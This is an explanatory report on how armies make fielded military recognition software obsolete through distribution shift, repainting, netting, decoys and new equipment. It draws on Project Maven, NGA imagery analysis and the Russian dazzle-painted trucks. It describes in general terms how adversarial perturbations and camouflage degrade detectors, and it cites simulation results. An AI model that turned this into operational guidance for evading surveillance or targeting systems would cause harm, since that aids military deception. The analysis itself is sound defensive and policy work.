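# How opponents make a fielded recognition system obsolete

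## What does it mean for an opponent to make a recognition system obsolete?

A recognition system is software that finds or names objects or signals in sensor data, such as aircraft in satellite photographs or a particular radar in a recording of radio signals. A classifier names what an image or signal contains, and a detector also marks where it is. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such software to get through more imagery than their analysts could look at. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a paper from an American policy organisation, lists missile launchers among the objects such software tracks and calls the technology mature.

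The owners of those launchers can make the tracking less reliable by repainting the vehicles, hiding them, building decoys or bringing in a model that nobody has photographed. Opponents make a recognition system obsolete when changes like these cause it to start failing, even though it passed every test before it entered service and nobody has changed its software.

### Learning from labelled examples

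Developers build a recognition system from labelled examples instead of writing rules for what a launcher looks like. They collect a large number of images, and people label each one ("launcher" or "no launcher") to make a training set. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, calls this process the training stage and contrasts it with the deployment stage, when the model has to deal with new, unlabelled images. Military engineers more often say that a system in real use is fielded.

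Developers choose a recognition system's training examples, but not which features it learns to rely on. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the algorithm itself learns how to link colours, patterns, textures and gradients to labels. If every launcher in the training set is dark green and stands on concrete, the system may rely on the colour and the concrete as much as on the launch tubes.

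Before fielding a recognition system, developers measure its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images that were not used in training. Suppose a detector is built to find one type of mobile missile launcher, a truck that carries and launches a missile. If the test images contain 1,000 of these launchers and the detector reports 950, the other 50 are misses. Recall is the share of the objects present that the system reports, in this case 95%. A false alarm is a report of a launcher where there is only something else, such as a lorry or a fuel tank. Recall does not include false alarms, so developers have to count them separately.

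Real detectors have done better than this imaginary one on their own test images. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) trained a detector for launcher vehicles on 2,733 satellite image chips with launchers and 2,272 without, all from Chinese missile sites. They split the examples into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. Recall was 99.7%, but fell to 97.5% when they added look-alikes, such as empty launch pads and bare missiles, to the images without launchers.

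Figures like these can mislead even when no opponent is involved. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a detector with 99% average accuracy would still make 88,000 errors in a search of 10,000 square kilometres, because the search involves millions of small overlapping image chips. Launchers are rare (the wider study area of about 90,000 square kilometres held only 16 missile sites), so nearly all of those errors would be false alarms. Interpreting a test score therefore requires knowing the setting in which the system will work.

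### The same software on different inputs

What does the 95% promise about launchers the detector has yet to meet? If the 1,000 test launchers are a random sample of those it will meet in use, elementary statistics gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way:

2 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

So recall in use should lie between 93.6% and 96.4% if the launchers in the field come from the same population as those in the test set. A larger test set would narrow this range further. But the range accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't apply once the population of launchers has changed.

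That population is called the distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs and what inputs of each kind look like. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those in its training and test sets. Here, a fielded system is obsolete when its software has not changed since it passed its tests, but its accuracy on current inputs has fallen too low for its job. Anyone who reruns the original test will get 950 out of 1,000 again. That result is still correct, but only for launchers that the opponent no longer shows.

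A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Suppose the opponent repaints 60% of its launchers, and the detector, still at 95% on the old paint, finds only 30% of the repainted ones. Overall recall is then

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 30% = 56%

The detector now reports 560 out of 1,000 launchers, where it used to report 950. These figures are invented, but the formula holds for any mixture of old and new. The damage depends on how much of the force the opponent has changed and how badly the detector does on the changed part. The detector can therefore become obsolete gradually, as the opponent repaints more of its force, and it may still work well against another country that operates the same launcher in the old paint.

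### Three causes of distribution shift

Statisticians classify shifts by what changes in the data. Let x be an image and y its correct label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the mix of images, p(x), while the relationship between image and label, p(y|x), stays the same. This happens when developers train a model on daytime pictures and users run it at night. In a label shift, the frequency of each label changes but each kind of object looks the same as before, as when most launchers leave a region. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds semantic shift, the appearance of classes that were absent from training, such as a new type of launcher.

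An opponent can bring about any of these. A good decoy also changes p(y|x), the link between image and label, since an image that used to mean "launcher" may now mean plywood and canvas. The statistical categories describe what has gone wrong with the data, but not who caused it or whether anyone did. *Robustness and Distribution Shift* (Steinhardt, 2020) separates adversaries who try to fool a model from a world that changes on its own. For fielded military systems, it helps to split the adversaries again, which gives three causes: changes nobody intended, perturbations that an attacker computes from a model, and real changes that an opponent makes to equipment or behaviour.

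Inputs usually change without anyone intending to defeat the system, because weather, season, lighting and viewing angle vary. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, publicly described a military example, an experiment with a target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first did well on slanting views from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost straight above, and Simpson estimated that it was right about 25% of the time.

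The 90% figure is the program's own confidence in its answers under the new conditions, where its accuracy was 25%. Defense One gives no measured accuracy for the original conditions, so the size of the fall is unknown. The fall can't be attributed to viewing angle alone, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. Simpson attributed the failure to the wrong training data. The episode is five years old and concerns an experimental program that was never fielded, as far as the account shows. It still shows that a recogniser can be badly wrong, with high confidence, without any action by an opponent.

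Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested networks on images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path, by day or night and through cloud. The networks had to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart, so blind guessing would score 2.5%. Shaya held the amount of training data fixed and varied only how steeply the radar looked down. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on new images from that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, to 39% at 30 degrees and to 26% at 45.

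Models trained on ordinary ground-level photographs can struggle with aerial images, partly because they rely on features such as car wheels. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) points out that wheels are not visible from directly above.

A change of surroundings can do even more harm. In a separate experiment, Shaya trained a network on vehicles in two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, where it scored 96.8%. On the same kinds of vehicle in factory, urban and woodland scenes, it scored 22.8%. Blanking out everything around the vehicle in both training and testing raised that to 30.8%. The network had partly learned the ground the vehicles stood on, which hurt its performance on new ground, but most of the loss remained even with the background removed.

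Crafted perturbations, often called adversarial examples, come out of a calculation. The attacker starts with an image that the model gets right and searches for the smallest change that makes it err. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, writes this as

x = x_base + δ

where x_base is the original image and δ the added pattern. An attacker who has the model can compute, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would lower the score for "launcher", take a small step in that direction and repeat. An attacker without the model may still be able to submit images and study the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call these white-box and black-box attacks, and note that people often can't see the alteration.

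The trick can work on physical objects. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, describe how researchers got vision systems to ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on them. They also tell an invented story in which insurgents steal the code of an American targeting system, use it to compute deceptive graphics, and paint these on the roofs of their own vehicles and of school buses. The theft makes the plot possible, because an attacker can't craft a perturbation without the model, a similar one to practise on, or a way to test attempts.

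Real changes to equipment or behaviour don't require such access. An army can repaint its launchers, cover them with netting, drive them only at night, park inflatable copies in the open or replace them with a new variant. It can do this without knowing anything about machine learning or which software its opponent runs, as long as it suspects that it is being watched from overhead. A human analyst may see through the change at once, as with the zebra stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in occupied Ukraine in 2026, but the software can still fail.

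Adversarial adaptation is a distribution shift that an opponent causes on purpose, in response to being observed. It includes crafted perturbations, but fielded systems become obsolete mainly through changes to real equipment and behaviour, which any army can make.

These causes can overlap. If a crew paints a computed pattern on a real truck, the result is both a crafted perturbation and a new paint job. An army may also adopt a new launcher simply because its missile flies further, and the detector's recall drops just as it would if the launcher had been designed to fool it. Intent doesn't change the images that arrive that week, but it greatly affects what happens afterwards.

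### What a deliberate opponent adds

An opponent, unlike the weather, can choose the change that a detector handles worst. Suppose launchers could plausibly change in four ways, and the detector's recall would be 90%, 85%, 75% or 30% depending on which change occurs. If each is equally likely, expected recall is 70%. An opponent who knows which change works best will choose it every time, so the recall to expect is the worst case, 30%. Real opponents seldom know this much, because they rarely see the detector's output, and they may waste effort on a change that achieves nothing. But they can learn from what happens to their launchers. If repainted launchers survive and the others don't, the crews have found a weak point without ever seeing the software.

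The other difference appears after a repair. After Simpson's diagnosis in 2021, the obvious remedy was to collect images from near-vertical angles and retrain. That might be slow and expensive, but the laws of perspective would not change in response, so the work would keep its value. An opponent, however, can respond to the retrained system. The survey of performative prediction, a field that studies models whose use alters the data they later meet, represents this dependence by writing the data distribution as D(θ), where θ stands for the settings of the model in use. Developers who retrain to suit the new data change θ, which may change the distribution again.

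In the launcher example, the developers gather images of the new paint and retrain, which brings recall back to 95% on both old and new paint. The opponent still has the same reason to repaint, and now has some experience of what works. If a second scheme is as effective as the first and spreads to 60% of the launchers, recall falls to 56% again. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, described this cycle to RFE/RL and expects any particular paint job to stay effective only briefly. The retrained model also works only until the opponent adopts another effective scheme.

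## How do intelligence analysts use recognition systems, and why are they exposed?

A repainted launcher does the most harm where people rely on software to choose which images to open. Imagery intelligence, the study of satellite and aerial pictures to learn what other countries are doing, is moving towards this.

### From image to report

In the United States, much of this work falls to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). It starts when managers decide where to point a satellite or send a drone. In the older routine, an analyst then scans each image by eye, compares it with earlier images of the same place and reports what has appeared, left or moved. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, writes in the SCSP paper *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that American agencies still rely mainly on people scanning images manually.

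Recognition software sits between the sensor and the analyst. NGA runs newly collected images through its models, which return detections, typically a box around an object with a label, a confidence score and a location. The objects are tiny relative to the image. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture at an airport passport gate, while the things NGA looks for fill about 0.02%. That is equivalent to a square about 1.4 centimetres wide on a print one metre square.

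The analyst opens the flagged images, throws out the mistakes and works out what the remaining objects mean. In Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford, gave the example of trucks on a bridge. Software can count the trucks, but a person has to judge why they are there. The analyst's report then goes to a commander or a political leader.

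Detections also affect which images are collected next. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, alerts go to the people and systems that collect images as well as to analysts. So when the software misses a launcher, the agency may also lose the closer look that an alert would have prompted. Some products now reach their readers without going through an analyst. Freedberg (2025) reported that NGA labels these "machine-generated GEOINT" (short for geospatial intelligence) to tell commanders that no human has worked on them.

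### Change, tracking and exact types

The software does three jobs, and an opponent's changes affect each of them differently.

Change detection compares a new image with a baseline of earlier ones and flags differences, such as new construction or vehicles on a previously empty field. Whitworth links this to the agency's warning mission, the search for anything out of the ordinary. The software doesn't have to identify a new object to flag it, so a launcher of an unknown type parked in the open can still trigger an alert. The method is weaker where the scene changes constantly or where the opponent operates indoors.

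Tracking, which Pierson calls persistent object monitoring, follows a ship, vehicle or launcher from one image to the next. The software has to match the object in today's image to the one in yesterday's. In Pierson's example, analysts marked a container ship as suspicious and an automated system then monitored it. If a green vehicle enters a shed and comes out painted with stripes, the software may end the old track and start a new one.

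Targeting often requires knowing a vehicle's exact type. Pierson observes that an analyst can often make do with "tank" or "truck", while someone choosing targets may need to know whether a tank is a T-72 or a T-90, because the difference has operational and legal consequences and can affect the risk of escalation. The T-90 is based on the T-72, and the two Russian tanks look much alike from above. A classifier therefore has to rely on small details, which crews can cover with netting or alter with extra armour. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed collection of images can quickly become obsolete for this job. Whitworth, quoted by Defense One (2025), wants several layers of evidence before anyone distinguishes enemy from non-enemy.

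The same change can make a recognition system fail at one task without affecting another. A camouflage net may prevent a system from identifying a tank, while the system still detects that something new has appeared at the edge of a wood.

### Project Maven since 2017

The best-documented American attempt to put such software into daily use is Project Maven. By 2017, American drones were filming more video than anyone could watch. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project that year, describes five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved the project in April 2017 to have software pick out objects in that video. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it until late 2021.

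Getting labelled examples was an early obstacle. Manson told The Wire China that the team had several years of stored footage but couldn't use it. Military volunteers then labelled new images inconsistently, and some got so frustrated that they scrawled swear words on the images. The team turned to commercial firms, with mixed results.

The first algorithms were fielded before the end of 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes a version for video from small ScanEagle drones in the Middle East, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from users at the time. Manson's later account of a deployment in Somalia is much less favorable. She explained in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the software judged each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it marked everything. The analysts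 soon stopped using it.

The project then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside the analysts and tune the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob that might hide a weapon. Opinions began to shift when, during a live operation, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018. Google, an early supplier, decided that year not to renew its contract after its staff protested. In 2020 the project began training models on satellite photographs. Meanwhile the software company Palantir was building a display that became Maven Smart System. The name Maven now covers both this platform and NGA Maven, the set of models that recognise objects in images. The platform's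 map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces and places that must not be hit in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models had to work on new terrain and against a new enemy. Manson told The Wire China that they failed to recognise tanks and couldn't pick out objects in snow. American staff collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the models on them. By May, Kraus writes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, with 267 on its busiest day.

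As of 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that directs American operations for a region or function) has Maven Smart System. American forces used it in the war against Iran, where they struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, although Manson cautions that AI may not explain that pace. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. *Cameron Stanley* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) says the Pentagon now also uses it for logistics and budgets. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

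As the platform has spread, people have been doing less of the checking. Humans used to act at six points in the decision cycle Manson studied. She found in 2023 and 2024 that, with Maven Smart System, computers were replacing them at three of these points and the human was becoming a supervisor at another. Commanders still made the final decision to strike. One officer described rapidly approving the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

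### How accurate is Maven?

Published figures are few and come from very different settings.

| Setting | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video, Middle East, a week into combat trials in 2017 | about 80% accuracy | Trajectory Magazine |
| Drone video, early use in Somalia | more than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| The Philippines, after training on desert scenes | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
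| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| US military tests, reported by Bloomberg in 2024 | about 60% for Maven, 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

These numbers aren't directly comparable. The Somali figure describes false alarms. The 2024 figure is the share of objects that Maven identified correctly, which sounds closer to recall, but the published summaries don't define it or give the number of false alarms. According to the summaries, the training data leaned towards deserts and results were worse elsewhere.

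The 84% figure for human analysts also calls for caution, because it comes from certain analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps working on certain images. Manson says the Maven team struggled to compare its algorithms with people because it had no baseline for human performance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, argues that there may be no such thing as a single "human accuracy". In a careful re-examination of ImageNet, a well-known collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, the best human labeller had an error rate below 1% on 590 classes of objects and beat the best models. The result depended on who did the labelling and which classes were counted.

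Tech Brew was still citing the 2024 comparison in 2026. NGA's account of Maven lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance among its achievements, but gives no figures. MeriTalk (2025) reported that the agency has set up formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models. The Pentagon began a large collection effort on Chinese ships in 2023, but Manson says that accuracy on them is still lower than anyone would want.

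Officials have been more forthcoming about speed. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the delay in producing detections had improved by 80% in a year. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts got through 40% more imagery in a year with the software's help. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that a targeting cell in one exercise cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes. These figures don't measure accuracy, and a detector that missed every repainted launcher would get through the images just as quickly.

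### Why intelligence is a hard setting

Intelligence agencies, unlike most users of image recognition, photograph things whose owners are trying to hide them. Those owners choose where a launcher stands, what covers it and what stands beside it. If they also know which images the developers trained on, they can work out the system's likely blind spots, as Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory told Breaking Defense in an earlier report on flawed training data.

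The equipment that matters most is often rare. The whole area that Cannaday and colleagues studied had only 16 missile sites, and a new type of launcher may exist in only a few copies that seldom leave their sheds. If a test set contains 20 examples, each miss lowers measured recall by five percentage points. Developers can't make up the shortage by buying ordinary pictures, because people still have to find and label the right objects. Pierson adds that the agencies have almost as great a need for good examples of objects that are not launchers.

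Analysts find out late, if at all, whether their identifications were correct. A radiologist who suspects a tumour can order a biopsy and get a reliable answer within days, but an analyst who reports a launcher in a forest can't send anyone to look, and the other side won't confirm it. Even destroying the target may not show whether the analyst was right. In Ukraine, the early models couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing strike damage. Breaking Defense pointed out that without ground truth, users may never realise that their software keeps making the same mistake.

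Misses are harder to catch than false alarms, which analysts can reject when they check the flagged image. A miss gives them no flagged image to check, and they may report the lack of detections as a finding, such as that a valley has no launchers. In October 1962, American photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy acted on their report. He would also have acted on a mistaken report that the island was clear.

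The value of a blank result depends on the detector's recall. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a launcher is hiding in a valley, and then the software finds nothing. If analysts weed out all false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance that the launcher is there:

0.20 × (1 − recall) / [0.20 × (1 − recall) + 0.80]

At 95% recall, the chance that a launcher is there but undetected is 1.2%, and a commander might reasonably send forces through. After the repainting in the earlier example, recall is 56% and the chance is 10%. The screen is blank in both cases, so analysts who still believe recall is 95% will report the lower risk. If the enemy unit has more launchers, the risk of missing all of them falls less than one might expect, because launchers in the same new paint tend to go undetected together.

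### Should software look first?

Pierson wants agencies to reverse the older routine, so that software makes the first pass over imagery by default and analysts scan by hand only when a case demands it, justifying the choice each time. She thinks machines sort images faster and more consistently, which frees people to judge what a find means and what to do about it. She compares this with the best use of AI in radiology, where software looks for anomalies and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. She also argues that China gains an advantage at sea by monitoring ships automatically and continuously, even if it misclassifies some vessels.

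Pierson sees the main obstacle as institutional. Agencies reward analysts for their own judgements and hold them personally responsible for mistakes, so analysts have good reason to check everything themselves. They may also wonder what their skill is worth if a machine detects the object first.

Analysts still have a reason to scan pictures the software hasn't flagged. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), a study of people searching pictures for armed figures, distinguishes search errors, in which a person never looks at the target, from recognition errors, in which the person looks at it but takes it for something harmless. If analysts open only flagged pictures, every launcher the software misses becomes a search error for them, however experienced they are. They might easily recognize a truck painted in zebra stripes, but only if they open the picture.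 With recall at 56%, meaning that the software flags 56% of the launchers, they can find at most that share.

The comparison with radiology is weak on this point. Tumours don't change their appearance in response to new detection software, and many that doctors miss are found later, when the patient becomes ill.

Analysts who scan also help keep the software current. NGA wants to turn more of their recorded observations into training labels, and someone has to make the first observation of a new launcher. Feedback on the software's output can't replace these observations. According to Breaking Defense, Deborah Frincke, then research director of the National Security Agency, told a conference that her agency let analysts give each result a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such ratings help correct false alarms, but analysts can't rate a launcher that the software never reported.

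Pierson replies that no workforce can look at everything. She writes that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year, and NGA expects its data could triple over the next five to ten years. Whitworth made a similar case to Congress in *Testimony of VADM Frank D Whitworth*, describing a "data deluge" and AI as a way to sort through it. Leaving an image unopened is also a search error, and people miss things even in the images they do open, as the raid in Somalia showed.

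Rough arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Treat the 2024 figures as recall, 60% for software and 84% for people, and suppose that launchers are spread evenly through the imagery. Software that covers all of it finds 60% of them. Analysts who can view a tenth of it find 8.4%. To match the software by scanning alone, they would have to view

0.60 / 0.84 = 71%

of all the images. That favours Pierson heavily. Now let the software's recall drop to 10%, the bottom of the range in Ukraine. The break-even share falls to 12%, and a modest number of analysts could do better than the machine. They would probably do better still in practice, since they would start with the places where launchers are most likely to be.

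Analysts have too many images to view them all by hand, but that doesn't mean agencies should stop looking at unflagged ones. Pierson's proposal allows exceptions, and it matters a great deal how agencies choose them. If analysts scan by hand only where they already suspect a problem, they will rarely find equipment they had no reason to expect. Spot checks of randomly chosen images give them at least a chance of finding it.

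As a condition of the plan, Pierson also wants agencies to buy systems that developers keep retraining, but she complains that secrecy rules and slow approvals now get in the way. If agencies adopt the new routine before they solve that problem, opponents will have more time to exploit each change that fools the system, and fewer people will be looking at the images that would reveal it.

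## What can an opponent change about what the system sees?

An army can change the images and signals that reach a recognition system by methods ranging from applying paint to fielding a new type of weapon. The table lists the main options in rough order of cost, though a large fleet of decoys can cost more than a new mode for one radar.

| Change | What differs in the data | Usual error | Main cost | How long it is likely to work |
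|---|---|---|---|---|
| New paint | Colour and surface pattern | Misses | Paint and labour | Until developers retrain on the pattern |
| Altered outline | Edges, shape, visible parts | Misses, wrong type | Nets, branches or scrap, and time to remove them | Partly even after retraining, because hidden parts stay hidden |
| Decoys | Number of objects that look right | False alarms | From paint on tarmac to thousands of dollars each | Until sensors pick up a difference from the real thing |
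| New routines and hiding places | Place, time and surroundings | Misses, often because no picture exists | Lost time, fuel and wear | Until the observer learns the new habits |
| Wartime reserve modes | Radio frequency, pulse timing, modulation | Misses, wrong names | Design and secret testing in advance | Until an opponent records and analyses the mode |
| New equipment | Potentially everything | Misses, wrong names | Years of development | Until analysts identify it and gather examples |

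Photographs and wreckage show that armies make several of these changes. Their effect on recognition software is much less certain, because published measurements come from laboratories and simulations, not combat.

### New paint

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black-and-white stripes began to appear on social media. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a 30 May report about a KamAZ heavy truck. Such trucks carry supplies through occupied Ukraine, where Ukrainian drones were hitting vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of these drones, the US-made Hornet, reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, its operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then dives towards it by itself.

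Stripes change a truck's colours and surface pattern but not its shape or size. According to Fast Company (2026), that might be enough to make the drone miss the truck, because the drone passes by any object whose confidence score is below a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and the stripes lower the truck's score from 0.8 to 0.5, the drone passes it by, even if "truck" is still the software's best guess.

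A second pattern appeared almost at once, so developers had two to deal with. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026), published on 1 June, described straight zebra bands on some trucks and leaf-like swirls on others, both running over the wheels and tyres. RFE/RL suggested that the patterns might already be evolving, which is possible, though two days leave very little time for Ukraine to retrain its software and for Russia to respond. In the captions to Newdick's photographs, the zebra truck is a KamAZ and the truck with swirls is a Ural, another make, so two workshops may simply have painted in different styles.

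Nobody has published measurements of how either pattern affects Ukrainian software. Humphreys, the aerospace expert who described the retraining cycle to RFE/RL, thinks the paint may work better than many people realise. A Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) thought it was unlikely to have any effect on modern algorithms. Much depends on the sensor. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, told the outlet that the paint would protect very little against drones that rely mainly on thermal cameras, which pick up heat from the engine.

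The stripes also make a truck easier for a human drone operator to spot. Newdick adds that developers could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The paint would then identify the truck as Russian. But Marijan sees a danger for Ukraine, because software trained too aggressively on the pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. An article from The Economist, republished by Infobae in July, reports that some Russian drones now also have dazzle paint. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government technology programme, told the magazine that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia, but the article gives no figures.

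Simulations offer a rough idea of what paint can do to a detector that looks down from above. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, put patterns on virtual vehicles and calculated a net loss:

(vehicles newly missed − vehicles newly found) / vehicles found before

Random blocks of five colours taken from the surroundings cut recall by a net 3% in the simple simulator that had supplied the detectors' training images, and by 20% in a more realistic one. A recall of 95% would fall to 92% or 76%. When the researchers used the detectors to compute where the colours should go, and left the windows clear, the losses rose to 13% and 45%. With no limits on colour or detail, they reached 96% and 70%, but such patterns may require an expensive vinyl printer and trained installers. None of the tested patterns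 was a zebra stripe. The detectors also did clearly worse on real photographs than detectors trained on real ones.

The Russian stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British navy introduced in 1917, though dazzle had a different purpose. Its designer, the artist Norman Wilkinson, wanted submarine commanders to misjudge a ship's course and distance, not to overlook the ship.

The wartime statistics on dazzle are mixed. Fast Company reports a British Admiralty analysis from 1918 in which submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and other ships on 1.12%. But among ships that torpedoes hit, 43% of the painted ones sank, against 54% of the others. Hits amidships were also rarer on painted ships, at 41% against 52%. If an attack was equally likely to produce a hit in both groups, sinkings per sailing were proportional to

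painted: 1.47% × 0.43 = 0.63%
unpainted: 1.12% × 0.54 = 0.60%

The two effects then nearly cancel. The comparison may also be unfair to the paint if painted ships sailed on more dangerous routes.

American figures look better for dazzle. Between March and November 1918, the United States lost 78 uncamouflaged merchant ships of more than 2,500 tons and only 18 camouflaged ones. But Fast Company doesn't report how many of each kind were at sea, and the camouflaged ships did better only if they made up more than about 19% of the traffic, which was their share of the losses (18 of 96). The benefit is still disputed even though navies kept records of these voyages, so a few photographs of striped trucks can't show whether their paint works.

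### Altered outlines

Nets, branches and scrap hide parts of a vehicle and break up its edges. In the best available test on real photographs, this reduced the detector's performance more than a change of surface did. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector draws accurate boxes around objects and names them correctly.

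| Vehicles in the test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 |
| Netting | 60.4 |
| Foliage | 54.1 |

The score for all the camouflaged images was 56.8. Multi-spectral camouflage, a covering meant to work against infrared sensors as well as the eye, changes a vehicle's texture but leaves most of its contours visible. Nets and foliage lowered the score more, which Stein and colleagues attribute to their breaking up the silhouette. The comparison is imperfect because they found multi-spectral examples for only four vehicle types and used seven for the rest.

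The pictures were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles in them remained easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart, such as two tracked vehicles with turrets. This test can't show whether a net would hide a vehicle completely from a satellite or stand out as an odd patch on a field.

Nets and branches are cheap, but crews need time to put them up and take them down. This camouflage may stay useful longer than paint because retraining can teach a detector what a netted tank looks like but can't recover the shape of a turret that the net hides.

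Russia has put car tyres on parked aircraft. A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base, and pictures of other aircraft types followed. Cotovio and Mezzofiore, in *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, could not verify the purpose, but experts told them the tyres might add protection against drones and make the aircraft less visible. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) favours another explanation, that the tyres might stop missiles from matching infrared images of the aircraft to stored pictures of targets. Ukraine had recently begun to use such missiles.

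In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told a public discussion that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. The War Zone took this as confirmation that Russia was using tyres for this purpose, but Moore called it a "classic unclassified example" and cited no test or miss rate. Her remark makes it more plausible that tyres can confuse software, but it doesn't establish that any Ukrainian missile missed an aircraft because of them.

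The losses from Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 are weak evidence about whether the tyres would have fooled a machine. More than 100 small drones emerged from trucks near the bases and struck bombers. Footage in Forecast International's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Bomber Fleet in Elaborate Drone Plot* (2025) shows tyres on the wings of some aircraft. But pilots steered the drones through a live video link, and a person can recognise a bomber under a few rows of tyres. Ukraine's security service, quoted in Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*, said that some drones switched to AI along a planned route after they lost their signal.

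### Decoys

Decoys mainly cause false alarms. Suppose a region holds 100 launchers and 100 convincing decoys, and a detector reports 95 of the launchers and 90 of the decoys. Recall is still 95%, but only 95 of the 185 reports, or 51%, are correct. Anyone who tracks only recall will see no change, but the crews who act on the reports will waste nearly half their effort.

The simplest decoys are flat images, such as the bomber outlines Russia has painted on the tarmac at Engels. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*, the air power analyst Justin Bronk suggests that such outlines could draw in attack drones whose simple cameras recognise aircraft shapes. A painted bomber costs almost nothing, but it has no height or engine heat, so other sensors should expose it.

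More convincing decoys cost more. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* describes Ukrainian decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar echo of real equipment. Russia has claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS, American truck-mounted rocket launchers, than Ukraine ever received. Decoys and propaganda may each explain part of the excess. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because a decoy also has to imitate the normal activity around an aircraft.

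Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale in its air attacks on Ukraine. *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation from November 2024, traces the plan to late 2022. Russia would send armed Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design, together with dozens of unarmed drones. One person with knowledge of production said the factory was making about 40 decoys and about 10 armed drones a day, and that each armed drone cost an estimated $50,000. By then decoys made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine, according to this person and a Ukrainian electronics expert.

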